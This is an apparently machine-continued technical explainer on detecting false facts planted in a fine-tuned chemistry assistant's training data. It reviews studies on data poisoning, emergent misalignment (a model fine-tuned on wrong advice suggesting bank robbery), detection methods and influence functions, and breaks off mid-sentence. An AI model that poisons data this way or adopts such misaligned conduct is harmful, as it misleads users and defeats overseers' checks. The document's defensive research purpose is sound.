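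Their analysis concerns true facts and a very small model, so applying it to *RESTOR* is a conjecture. It does explain how damage to one relation, such as birthplace, can spread from one person to another. An investigator could look for this mechanism by checking whether the wrong answers are unusually similar. If the assistant gives the same few boiling points for many different elements, it may have stopped using the element's name.

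Rezaei and colleagues also damaged a model without planting any consistent false fact. They took 3,107 passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset built on Wikipedia, and replaced common names with those of five targeted people. In one altered passage, the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau gives a Golden Globe-nominated performance in *Dreamgirls*. Accuracy on the five people fell from 67.28% to 30.86%. The passages attached the lives of many different people to Cousteau's name, so they gave him no single wrong occupation or birthplace. Five people are too few for a precise estimate, but a loss of 36 points suggests that confusion about who or what a name refers to can do more damage than a set of definite errors. It would also be harder to trace, because no individual passage contains the wrong answer that the model later gives.

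### Sound reasoning from a false premise

Chlorine displaces bromine from a bromide solution because it is the stronger oxidising agent. Suppose the assistant has learned that iodine is the most electronegative halogen, and a student asks what happens when iodine is added to a chloride solution. The assistant may infer that iodine displaces chlorine. This is a sensible inference from a false premise, and the assistant can make it even if no planted pair mentions displacement. Slocum and colleagues saw models use a planted baking temperature in a similar way when writing code for a smart oven.

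Xie and colleagues tried to lower a model's accuracy on medical questions about fever by training it on false explanations instead of bare wrong answers. They combined 125 fever questions, each with a short explanation arguing for a wrong answer, with 1,300 correct examples on other subjects. Accuracy on fever fell from the base model's 79.8% to 71.6%, and accuracy on everything else fell from 82.1% to 78.9%. A model trained on the 1,300 correct examples alone scored 79.2% on fever and 81.1% on everything else, so most of the fall on fever came from the false examples.

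Xie and colleagues say that the false explanations damaged the model's reasoning about fever. The test cannot show that directly, because they told the model to name its chosen option first and counted only that letter, so it gave its wrong answers without any written reasoning. A simpler possibility is that explanations did more damage than bare answers because each explanation contains several false statements and a bare answer contains only one. The two experiments also differed in other ways, since the questions with explanations were newly written to be closely about fever and that dataset had fewer correct examples. The contrast with bare answers suggests that the explanations caused the damage, but doesn't isolate them as the cause.

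Correct examples on the targeted subject gave some protection. With the total number of correct examples fixed at 1,300, including 50 about fever did not improve fever accuracy (70.5%), but including 400 raised it to 75.4%, a little under half of the lost accuracy. This is a smaller recovery than one might hope for from the loss formula, probably because the examples answered other questions about fever and did not contradict each false statement directly.

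### The line between true and false

An informal experiment used probes to test whether training on a false claim reduces how well a model separates true statements from false ones in general, including statements unrelated to the claim. The experimenter trained LoRA adapters for two Llama-3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on synthetic documents built around one of three grossly false claims: that cakes need frozen butter in the batter, that astronomers had found a new dwarf planet in 2024, or that the results of calculations depend on where they are done. Each claim had between 40,000 and 80,000 documents.

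The probe is simple. If μ_T and μ_F are the average activations for known true and false statements, and a is the activation for a new statement, then

w = μ_T − μ_F, and p = σ(wᵀa)

where σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. A model that separates truth from falsehood clearly should give a p near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. The table shows the average p for true statements minus the average for false ones, over 40 plain statements such as "The Great Wall of China is in China".

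| Training data | 3-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| False: frozen butter | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| False: new dwarf planet | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| False: mathematics varies by place | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Factually neutral dialogues | – | 0.88 |
| Truthful assistant conversations | – | 0.89 |
| Mathematical reasoning | – | 0.75 |

Every false claim narrowed the gap, and it stayed narrower when the experimenter refitted the probe after training. But ordinary mathematical text (last row) lowered the larger model's score by 0.13, almost as much as the average of 0.15 for the false claims. Much of the effect may therefore come from a change in the kind of text rather than from the false claims themselves. A narrower gap also does not mean more wrong answers. Even the worst-affected model gave true statements an average of 0.70 and false ones 0.03.

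In the same experiment, planting a false claim sometimes also raised the probe's scores for related claims. In the smaller model, the frozen-butter documents raised the score by 0.53 for the claim itself and by 0.27 for claims that would follow from it. In the larger model, the claim's score rose by 0.38, but the related claims' scores didn't rise. Scores for unrelated statements also moved more in the smaller model. These results suggest that larger models may confine the damage better, but the evidence is tentative because each group had only 20 statements and no model had more than 8 billion parameters.

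Sutradhar and Roger's single-fact models became worse at telling real entities from invented ones, which is further evidence that false-fact training can blur a distinction well outside the planted subject. However, this route has the least support of the four. Both studies used thousands of documents for each claim, and neither shows that a hundred pairs in an otherwise sound dataset would have the same effect.

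### True facts can also raise the error rate

Fine-tuning can make a model less accurate even when every example is correct. Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2024 that models learn new facts slowly, and that as they learn them they give more wrong answers about things they already knew. This raised the possibility that unfamiliar facts, as well as false ones, do damage.

Ghosal and colleagues found that even true facts the model has already seen can do harm in fine-tuning if the model has stored them weakly, because training on such facts teaches it to guess from the type of question. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on true facts, and a little-known subset lowered later factual accuracy by 5–10%. Training on the better-known half of the data gave higher accuracy than training on the lesser-known half, by 7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and by 4% and 6% on two sets of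 questions about named entities. The difference remained in a simulation where the model had seen every fact during pre-training.

The form of the examples also affects accuracy. When Xie and colleagues trained only on correct examples with long explanations, averaging almost 2,000 Chinese characters, accuracy on fever fell to 68.9%, lower than after the 125 false explanations. They attribute the fall partly to the model forgetting nearby knowledge and partly to the long texts disturbing how such a small model gives its answers.

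A drop in accuracy from the base model does not prove that somebody planted false facts. Fine-tuning on true facts about obscure halogen compounds might also make a model worse at answering questions about halogens. A fair comparison needs a model fine-tuned on true examples of the same length, format and obscurity.

### Damage that standard benchmarks miss

A company that relies on published benchmarks may not notice the damage. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues studied pre-training rather than fine-tuning. They trained models from scratch on The Pile, a large public text collection, and added fake medical articles. For six models with 1.3 billion parameters each, the fake articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the training batches. Each model's articles covered general medicine, medications or neurosurgery.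 The researchers then read hundreds of passages from poisoned and unpoisoned models and judged whether the passages could harm a patient.

The poisoned models wrote more harmful text on the targeted topics and, as TechSpot reports, on medical subjects that the fake articles had not targeted. NYU Langone, the researchers' own institution, says that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data raised this risk. According to TechSpot, over 7% of answers at that level contained incorrect information. That figure is hard to interpret without an unpoisoned model's error rate, because models this small make many mistakes anyway. In a run of 104.7 billion tokens, the length that Alber and colleagues used for their larger models, 0.001% is about a million tokens of misinformation.

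The most popular open-source benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models. They included general tests of language and common sense, and medical tests such as MedQA, which uses questions from professional licensing exams. Like the chemistry company's overall score, these benchmarks cover too many topics to reveal errors about one. They are also multiple-choice, whereas the reviewers found the harm in free text. Another possible reason is that a model with 1.3 billion parameters probably scores not far above chance on licensing questions, so it has little accuracy to lose. The study is a good warning against relying on such benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the models' other medical knowledge was intact.

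The chemistry company therefore needs some questions that ask for a written explanation, as well as separate scores for each subject.

### Spread from wrong answers to conduct

Training on wrong answers can also change how a model behaves. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious replies to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

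Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that ordinary wrong advice has the same effect. For each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance, mathematics and science, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank. Every set of wrong answers led to misaligned replies, while none of the correct sets did. Subtle errors led to slightly more misaligned replies than obvious ones. The grader may have contributed to this difference, because it excluded absurd replies, which were more common after training on obvious errors.

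Wang and colleagues trace the change to features of the model's activations that correspond to kinds of character. One of these features is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious replies, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such replies. In their account, fine-tuning lowers the loss on wrong answers by strengthening a character who would give them, and that character also behaves badly in other ways.

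Whether this happens seems to depend on the share of false data. In mixtures of correct and subtly wrong health advice, misconduct appeared once 25% of the answers were wrong, while mixtures of secure and insecure code had to be 75% insecure. At 5% the models still behaved normally, though the feature had already become more active. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that when three sets of bad advice were diluted with an equal amount of ordinary chat data, only one of six small models showed significant misconduct, at a rate of 18% ± 8 points. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that over 40% of OLMo 3 7B's replies were misaligned after it trained on undiluted wrong advice about cars, careers or education. Before that training, more than 95% of its replies were aligned. The rate of misaligned replies varied widely between questions and was generally highest on those about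 safety and harm.

The invented halogen cluster makes up 1% of the company's data, so it would probably not change the assistant's conduct. Conduct is still worth testing, because the test takes little effort and a bad result would suggest that much of the dataset is wrong. A good result is only weak evidence that the data contains no planted facts, since unrelated data seems to dilute misconduct far more than it dilutes belief in a planted fact.

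### Measuring targeted damage

The earlier estimate of a 29-point loss on halogens is an example of what statisticians call a difference in differences. If T and C are the accuracies on the targeted and control capabilities, and the subscripts p and b stand for the poisoned model and the base model, then

D = (T_p − T_b) − (C_p − C_b)

For the chemistry assistant this gives

D = (50 − 74) − (77 − 72) = −24 − 5 = −29 points

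With a clean run (subscript c) in place of the base model, the result is the same: (50 − 80) − (77 − 78) = −29. The two versions differ by

(T_c − T_b) − (C_c − C_b)

which is the gain that honest fine-tuning would have brought to halogens, less its gain in the rest of chemistry. In the invented figures both gains are 6 points, so the difference is zero, as the base-model version has to assume. If honest data would have raised halogens by 10 points and other chemistry by 6, the measure would understate the targeted damage by 4 points.

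If the cluster also damages the control, D understates the damage to the target. The invented cluster lowers the score on other chemistry by 1 point, so D is −29 even though halogens lost 30 points compared with the clean run. With the untargeted people in *RESTOR* as the control, D would be −17.65 + 14.65 = −3 points, and an investigator who looked only at D would miss most of the damage. A control that shares relations with the target is therefore risky. For halogens, organic reaction mechanisms would be a better control than the boiling points of other elements. But the less a control resembles the target, the less reason there is to assume that both would have gained equally. Measuring both a near control and a distant one helps. If only the near one falls with the target, the damage has probably spread along a shared relation.

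Xie and colleagues' figures show how the measure behaves on real models. All the runs in this table used the same number of correct examples, none about fever.

| Training data | Fever | Other medicine | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 79.8% | 82.1% | – |
| 1,300 correct examples | 79.2% | 81.1% | +0.4 |
| The same plus 125 false | 71.6% | 78.9% | −5.0 |
| The same plus 250 false | 73.2% | 74.2% | +1.3 |
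| The same plus 500 false | 66.1% | 71.1% | −2.7 |

The model trained on correct examples alone serves as a clean run. Its two scores changed by nearly the same amount, so the assumption of equal gains held well here. In the rows with more false examples, D can mislead when read alone. With 250 false examples, D is positive, which suggests that fever was unharmed, but the fever score fell by 6.6 points and the score for the rest of medicine fell by 7.9. An investigator should always look at the two raw changes alongside D.

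Even the −5.0 is less certain than it looks, because the test contained only 183 fever questions. The fall from 79.8% to 71.6% is a difference of 15 questions. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 3 points for each model here and about 4.5 for the difference between two independent results. Both models answered the same questions, so the uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller, but one run on 183 questions can't establish a 5-point effect. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 points. A 29-point loss, like the one in the halogen example, would be clear with only 100 questions.

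## Finding the damaged area by examining the model

A hundred questions about halogens would expose the damage to the hypothetical chemistry assistant, but nobody at the company has a reason to ask them unless someone complains. The investigator first has to find the subject on which fine-tuning made the model worse.

### Testing topic by topic

The most direct method is to divide chemistry into topics, ask the base model and the fine-tuned model the same questions, and compare each topic's change in accuracy with the median change across all topics. This is the difference-in-differences measure with the other topics as the control. Sorting the training pairs by subject gives a first list of topics, at least one of which must contain planted pairs.

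Damage is hard to detect when topics are too broad. If halogens make up a quarter of the questions on "main-group elements", a 29-point loss on halogens lowers that topic's score by only about 7 points. The number of questions needed to detect a loss grows with the inverse square of its size, so a loss a quarter as large takes 16 times as many. Splitting every topic into four quadruples the number of topics but can cut the questions needed for each by a factor of 16. Finer division therefore saves questions until the topics become narrower than the damage, after which it adds tests without making any loss larger. Sorting the same questions by property as well as by element also helps, because damage can spread along a relation such as boiling point.

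Testing many topics produces false alarms. Suppose the company tests 200 topics at the 5% level, so it flags a topic if a fall that large would occur less than 5% of the time without damage from fine-tuning. If only halogens are damaged, the other 199 topics will produce about 199 × 0.05 ≈ 10 false alarms. The company will have about 11 suspect topics, with nothing to show which one is damaged.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each topic must then pass a threshold of 0.05/200 = 0.00025, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm to 5% or less. The stricter threshold requires more questions. Treating the two models' scores as independent, which is slightly cautious, the number for each topic is about

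n = (z_α + z_β)² [p_b(1 − p_b) + p_f(1 − p_f)] / D²

where p_b and p_f are the accuracies of the base and fine-tuned models and D is the loss relative to other topics. The threshold z_α, in standard errors, is 1.64 at the 5% level and 3.48 after the correction. Setting z_β to 1.28 gives a 90% chance of catching a real loss.

| Loss relative to other topics | Questions per topic at 5% | After correction for 200 topics |
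|---|---|---|
| 29 points | 45 | 120 |
| 10 points | 350 | 920 |

At 120 questions per topic, the company would need 24,000 questions with reliable answers. Testing in two rounds would take fewer than half as many. The first round would use 45 questions per topic, 9,000 in all, and flag about 11 topics at the 5% significance level. The second would test each flagged topic with 80 new questions at a threshold of 0.05/11. The questions have to be new because the model will have done badly on some of the flagged topics only by chance. The probability of catching the halogen damage would fall from 90% to about 81%, since both rounds would have to detect it.

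The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when the aim is a shortlist, or when several topics are damaged. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the m topics from smallest p-value to largest, where the p-value is the probability of a fall at least that large by chance. It finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most kq/m and flags the first k topics. With 200 topics and q = 10%, the threshold is 0.0005 for the smallest p-value, 0.001 for the second, and so on. On average, no more than about 10% of the flagged topics will be false alarms, provided the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction.

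Honest fine-tuning helps some topics more than others, and neither correction accounts for this. Suppose these harmless differences have a standard deviation of 4 points. With 120 questions the sampling error is about 6 points, so the combined standard deviation is √(4² + 6²) ≈ 7.2 points. A 29-point loss is four times that and still passes the corrected threshold of 3.48. A 10-point loss would never pass, however many questions the company wrote, because more questions reduce only the sampling error, and 10 is only 2.5 times the remaining 4 points. Even a careful survey could therefore miss a small cluster.

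### Searching for a poisoned task

Standard benchmarks are a poor substitute for such a survey. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open-weight models (2 to 32 billion parameters) on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks and 10 poisoned examples from another task, such as writing a poem from a title. Each poisoned answer contained something the attacker had chosen, such as the year 1997 or the word "Guatemala". The attack used no trigger, so any request for a poem could produce the chosen content.

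On the poem task, the planted content appeared in an average of 38.8% of answers, and 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70% in their most vulnerable setting. On tasks the attacker had not targeted, it appeared in 0.47% of answers on average, though two models averaged over 1%. Scores on three general benchmarks changed by an average of 1.0 point and by at most 3.4.

In *PoisonForge*, models trained with LoRA were far more susceptible (43.1%) than fully fine-tuned ones (4.7%). The paper attributes this to full fine-tuning diluting the poisoned signal, but its full fine-tuning also used a learning rate ten times lower, which may account for some of the difference. An investigator therefore can't assume that full fine-tuning protects a model.

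*PoisonForge* tests attacks but doesn't include a detector. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) introduces one for the same kind of attack. The detector needs only the outputs of the base and fine-tuned models, including their next-token probabilities.

The first stage looks for the task on which the two models differ most, using 4,229 prompts from 141 candidate tasks. The base model continues each prompt by up to 64 tokens, and both models then process the same text. At each position, the method compares their next-token probabilities p_b and p_f using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

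D_JS = ½ KL(p_f ‖ m) + ½ KL(p_b ‖ m), where m = ½(p_f + p_b)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. D_JS is zero when the two models make identical predictions. The method averages D_JS over each task and passes the three tasks with the highest averages to the second stage.

The second stage samples answers from both models and searches for strings of one to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never occur in the base model's. It flags the fine-tuned model as poisoned if such a string appears in at least 60% of its answers on any of the three tasks.

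The main test used 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. An attack counted as successful if at least 60% of answers on the targeted task contained the planted content, and 53 did. The first stage ranked the targeted task in the top three for 73 models, including 49 of the 53 successful attacks, but ranked it first for only 12. The complete method identified the right task for 56 models, including 45 of the successful attacks, and a wrong task for one. It identified the right task for 61 of 108 versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

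False positives were rare. In each of three repeat runs, the method flagged the same one of 30 clean models. It also flagged one or two of 48 other clean models, each fine-tuned on a different task. The recurring false alarms came from ordinary training, such as one model learning to write "make sure" in its dialogue summaries.

| Tasks passed to the second stage | Targeted task found, of 108 | Clean models flagged |
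|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 of 8 |
| 3 | 56 | 0 of 8 |
| 5 | 61 | 2 of 8 |
| 10 | 64 | 3 of 8 |
| All 141 | 16 | 21 of 30 |

The last row shows that testing everything makes the results worse. If the tasks were independent, a false-alarm rate of only 0.85% per task would be enough to flag 21 of 30 clean models over 141 tests. The number of correct results also falls sharply, because that row counts only the task the method finally reports, and a harmless task often scored higher than the poisoned one.

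The first stage also works less well when the sound training data covers more tasks. Sun and colleagues retrained 12 of the poisoned models with sound examples from 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20. Training on these examples produced larger differences on other tasks, which pushed the targeted task down the ranking. The method identified the right task for at most 2 of the 12 models, compared with 8 before. When the first stage passed on ten tasks instead of three, the method again identified the right task for 8. When the researchers removed the targeted task from the candidates, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

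### How far this carries over to false facts

The first stage should in principle work for planted facts. A false electronegativity changes the model's predictions about halogens, and comparing them with the base model's requires no answer key. However, a divergence shows only that the predictions changed, and it would be just as large if fine-tuning had corrected the base model's mistakes. The chemistry company's case is also harder because its 10,000 pairs will have changed the model's predictions on every chemistry topic.

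The second stage would probably miss a halogen cluster. It counts a string only if the string contains a word that appears in neither the prompt nor any of the base model's answers on the task. The base model will mention iodine somewhere in its answers on halogens, so "iodine is the most electronegative halogen" contains no new word. Similarly, a model trained to put "Birds" into its verses did so 92% of the time, but the detector missed it because the base model also wrote about birds. False facts also differ from question to question, so no single one is likely to appear in 60% of answers about halogens.

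The effects of false facts may also be less confined than those of the planted word in *PoisonForge*, which appeared in well under 1% of answers on other tasks. The false facts in *RESTOR* lowered accuracy on people they never mentioned. This spread makes the damage easier to notice but its centre harder to locate.

A sensible adaptation would keep the first stage and replace the second with questions that have known answers. The company would use the divergence to pick 10 or 20 topics and write questions only for those. This would save most of the work of the full survey, but the list might omit the damaged topic.

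### Reading the difference between two models

Comparing the models' internal activations can reveal a subject without a list of candidates. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a base model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 random web texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens they subtracted one model's activation from the other's and averaged over the texts:

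δ_j = average of (h_fine-tuned,j − h_base,j)

where h is the activation at a middle layer and j is the position in the text. They then interpreted δ in two ways. One was to convert it into words, with the logit lens and with Patchscope, a technique that inserts an activation into a prompt designed to make the model output the word it represents. The other was to add a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote. Asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model with planted facts about cakes produced baking instructions.

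The study covered 33 models, 20 of which had planted false facts. GPT-5 received these readings, asked the base and fine-tuned models up to five questions, and guessed what the fine-tuning had been about. A second language model graded the guesses. GPT-5 got at least the broad subject right for 91% of the models, and for 30% it earned one of the top two grades, which require specific details. When GPT-5 had 50 questions but no readings, the figures were 39% and 1%.

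The researchers explain the trace as a form of overfitting. Every training document is about the same subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time, even on unrelated text. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation along δ with the base model's. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text.

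Mixing in ordinary data removed most of the trace. Adding just 4,000 web texts to 40,000 documents about the planted facts weakened it considerably. With equal numbers of each, GPT-5 no longer averaged above 2 out of 5 in any setting, the grade for naming only the subject. One of the three models also learned the false facts less well, but the other two mostly retained them while the trace faded. A faint trace is therefore not evidence that the model learned nothing false.

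The halogen cluster is far more diluted, with 99 other pairs for each planted one. Those pairs are also about chemistry, so δ would probably encode "chemistry", which the company already knows. Averaging the differences separately over texts on halogens, noble gases and other topics might reveal more, but this study didn't test that.

Comparing outputs may work better than comparing activations when the planted documents are mixed with ordinary web text. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran both models on ordinary web text and subtracted the base model's score for every token from the fine-tuned model's. At each position they took the 100 tokens whose scores had risen most, then counted which tokens appeared most often across positions. This recovered more relevant words than activation differences did at every mixture tested, up to two web texts per planted document.

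The same method can separate subjects. Non-negative matrix factorisation groups tokens whose scores tend to rise in the same contexts. In a model with false facts about cake baking and Python code comments, it produced one group of baking words, another of coding words, and a third of capitalised fragments from the headings of the training documents. Kocher and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about how AI systems score answers, and then to conceal them. Words such as "Kotlin" and "chocolate" pointed to about a third of the beliefs. This is more encouraging for the chemistry company than the single-subject results, although none of the 52 beliefs was taught using a dataset that was 99% sound.

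Some methods recover the planted statements as well as their subject. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, let a fine-tuned model write freely from an opening as vague as "The", while exaggerating its differences from the base model at each token:

log p = (1 + β) log p_f − β log p_b, up to a constant

With β = 1 and no per-model adjustment, 16 of 20 model-and-subject combinations yielded at least two specific planted details on average, such as drug names and vote counts. The outputs also mentioned Dr. Elena Rodriguez, a fictional expert whom the language model that wrote the training documents had invented and reused across subjects. An investigator can search the dataset for such a name, but its frequency in the outputs is a poor guide to its frequency in the dataset, since she appeared in 49% of the outputs about cakes but only 0.5% of the cake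 documents. These models were narrowly fine-tuned, so it remains open whether the method would recover a cluster that makes up 1% of the data.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) turns activation differences into sentences. The method named the secret word for most of the models trained to play a word-guessing game, but a secret word is much simpler to identify than a set of false facts.

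### Truth probes and direct questions

An investigator without the base model could look for planted facts by applying a truth probe to statements about each subject and picking out those that the model outputs as fact but represents internally as false. The belief-depth experiments described earlier suggest that this would catch gross falsehoods but miss many plausible ones.

A probe is more useful for comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model. If the base model represents "fluorine is the most electronegative halogen" as true and the fine-tuned model represents it as false, the investigator should check the fact. But legitimate fine-tuning also corrects mistakes, so the change could be an improvement. If the investigator already has the base model, asking both models the question gives the same information with less work.

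Asking the model whether anyone taught it something false is no more promising. Fine-tuning changes the weights that produce the answer and leaves no separate record of what they produced before. The 39% that GPT-5 achieved by questioning alone overstates how well this approach works, because Minder and colleagues included six word-guessing models that openly revealed their game. Pressing the model on a particular answer doesn't help much either, since most plausible planted facts in Slocum and colleagues' experiments survived direct challenges and longer reasoning.

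Both approaches depend on some conflict within the model. A plausible falsehood that the model has learned well causes little conflict, because it contradicts little else the model has learned. The error can be detected only by comparing the finished model with something outside it, such as an answer key or the base model.

The halogen facts may be easier to catch because they conflict with other chemistry the model has learned. The investigator could ask the model directly which halogen is most electronegative, then ask it to work out the answer from atomic size and nuclear charge. If the first answer is iodine and the second is fluorine, the investigator can tell without an answer key that at least one is wrong. Repeating this across topics is an easy way to look for planted facts that the model contradicts when it reasons, but consistent answers would not show that a topic is free of planted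 facts.

### From a suspect subject to a list of wrong answers

Suppose the survey singles out halogens, and the assistant gets 60 of 120 questions wrong. The base model got about 31 wrong, so at least 29 of the assistant's errors are new. These are the best starting points for tracing. The investigator should reword each question several times, keep the errors that persist, and record both the assistant's wrong answer and the base model's right one. A chemist should also check the answer key. If the key contains a common misconception that the base model shared, a fine-tuned model that learned the correct fact will appear worse.

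This list of errors narrows the search but doesn't identify the pairs responsible. If 500 of the 10,000 training pairs concern halogens, a chemist can read them all, but a dataset a hundred times larger might contain 50,000 such pairs. Searching the data for a wrong answer, such as iodine displacing chlorine, may find nothing, because the assistant may have inferred it from other false statements. To trace such an answer, the investigator has to rank the training examples by how much each contributed to it.

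## Tracing wrong answers to individual training examples

Training data attribution ranks training examples by how much each contributed to a particular output. A pair's contribution is how much less probable the wrong answer would be if the company had trained on only the other 9,999 pairs. Measuring this directly for every pair would take 10,000 training runs. An influence function instead estimates the contributions from the finished model. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017.

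### The influence function

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, set out the derivation. Suppose training has found the weights that minimise the average loss over n examples:

(1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

At a minimum the slope is zero, so the pulls of the n examples cancel out. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε. It adds an extra slope of ε g_z, where g_z is its gradient, the list of slopes of its loss with respect to each of the model's weights. The weights have to shift by some amount Δ until the total slope is zero again. The size of that shift depends on the curvature matrix H, or Hessian, which describes how fast the slope changes as the weights move. A shift of Δ changes the slope by about HΔ, so

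HΔ + ε g_z = 0, which gives Δ = −ε H⁻¹ g_z

Each example starts with a weight of 1/n. Removing z therefore means setting ε to −1/n, which moves the weights by (1/n) H⁻¹ g_z. To find the effect on a test answer, multiply this shift by the gradient of the test answer's own loss, g_test:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

The factor 1/n is the same for every example, so the influence score usually leaves it out.

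In a hypothetical model with two weights, let H = diag(4, 1), so the loss curves four times as sharply along the first weight as along the second. Let g_test, the gradient of the loss on the model's wrong answer, be (2, 1). Multiplying it by H⁻¹ divides each entry by its curvature and gives (0.5, 1). A planted pair with gradient (2, 1) then scores 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2, and a clean pair with gradient (−2, 0.5) scores 0.5 × (−2) + 1 × 0.5 = −0.5. With 10,000 pairs, leaving out the planted one would raise the loss on the wrong answer by 0.0002, and leaving out the clean one would lower it by 0.00005. Dividing by curvature matters because a single example can hardly move a weight that the rest of the data tightly constrains.

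A higher loss on the wrong answer means that the model is less likely to give it, so a positive score marks a pair that made the wrong answer more likely, and a negative score marks one that made it less likely. The signs reverse if the investigator calculates g_test on the right answer, "fluorine", because removing a planted pair makes that answer more likely. They also reverse under the convention that Zhu and Cangelosi use, which measures the effect of giving an example more weight instead of removing it. To check which sign applies, the investigator can score the test answer as if it were a training example. Because training on an answer makes it more likely, pairs that promoted the test answer will have the same sign as this score.

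### Which answer to trace

The investigator should trace a short wrong answer rather than a long reply that contains it. In *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid 70 harmful examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on the mixture. When they traced prepared harmful replies, five gradient-based methods scored at least 0.999 on a measure of how precisely they ranked the hidden examples, where 1 is perfect. When they traced the model's own harmful replies, the same methods scored between 0.002 and 0.007, while a random order would score about 0.007.

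Jiao and colleagues attribute this to noisy gradients from the model's replies. The problem should be smaller for factual answers of one or two words, because the model's reply and the planted answer are often identical. If the error appears in a paragraph about displacement reactions, the investigator can ask a narrower question to get the one-word answer "iodine".

### Assumptions that large networks break

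The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop fine-tuning before then. Where they stop, the loss may curve downwards in some directions, which gives H negative eigenvalues and makes its inverse misleading. It may also be flat in some directions, which gives H zero eigenvalues and leaves it with no inverse. Zhu and Cangelosi describe the usual remedy, which is to replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, an approximation with no negative eigenvalues, and add a small constant λ to its diagonal. This damping makes the inverse stable but changes the scores. In the two-weight model, λ = 1 lowers the planted pair's score from 2 to 1.3.

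*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that such fixes make the formula estimate something other than the effect of removing an example. It also notes that the true effect of removing one example varies a good deal with the randomness of training. A change of 0.0002 in the loss is probably smaller than the difference between two runs on identical data, so a single retraining could not confirm it.

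The derivation also assumes that the change is small, as it is when one pair is removed from 10,000. But the score for a single pair does not account for examples that act together. If twenty pairs reword the same false claim, each may score low because the other nineteen would still teach it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting data, so a ranking remains a hypothesis until it is tested by retraining.

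The other obstacle is the size of H, which has one entry for every pair of weights. H has about 17 billion entries for a single rank-16 LoRA correction and about 280 trillion for the full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix it corrects.

### What the cheaper methods replace

TracIn does not use the Hessian H. A training step of size η on example z moves the weights by −η g_z, which lowers the loss on the test answer by about η g_test · g_z, where g_z and g_test are the gradients of the loss on z and on the test answer. TracIn adds up these dot products over checkpoints saved during training, so the model need not have reached a minimum. Benchmarks often use a version called Grad-Dot, which calculates the dot product only once, on the finished model.

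A dot product favours examples with large gradients, whatever their subject. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* that these tend to be examples with short answers, because the loss is an average over tokens and a long answer averages out more of the variation. Gradient similarity, or Grad-Sim, removes the effect of size by dividing the dot product by the magnitudes of both gradients. The result is the cosine of the angle between them. The table adds a third pair to the invented model, a clean one with a one-word answer.

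| Invented training pair | Gradient | Influence score | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | (2, 1) | 2 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Clean | (−2, 0.5) | −0.5 | −3.5 | −0.76 |
| Clean, one-word answer | (6, −2) | 1 | 10 | 0.71 |

The dot product ranks the one-word clean pair first, while the influence score and the cosine both rank the planted pair first.

LESS also uses the cosine, but it adjusts the training gradients to match Adam, the optimiser most developers use, which scales the step for each weight by the size of that weight's recent gradients. It also compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection, which saves storage and roughly preserves the angles between gradients.

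DataInf and EK-FAC keep the curvature but approximate it. The curvature matrix H is an average of large matrices, one per training example, and inverting that average takes a lot of computation. DataInf instead inverts each example's matrix, using a simple formula, and averages the results. This gives a different answer. For curvatures of 1 and 4, the inverse of the average is 1/2.5 = 0.4, but the average of the inverses is 0.625. EK-FAC treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's curvature from two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A 4,096 by 4,096 layer then needs about 34 million numbers instead of 280 trillion. EK-FAC also adjusts the strength of the curvature along its main directions.

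RepT, the method that Li and colleagues propose, replaces the gradient of the weights with information from a single layer. For each example it joins two vectors:

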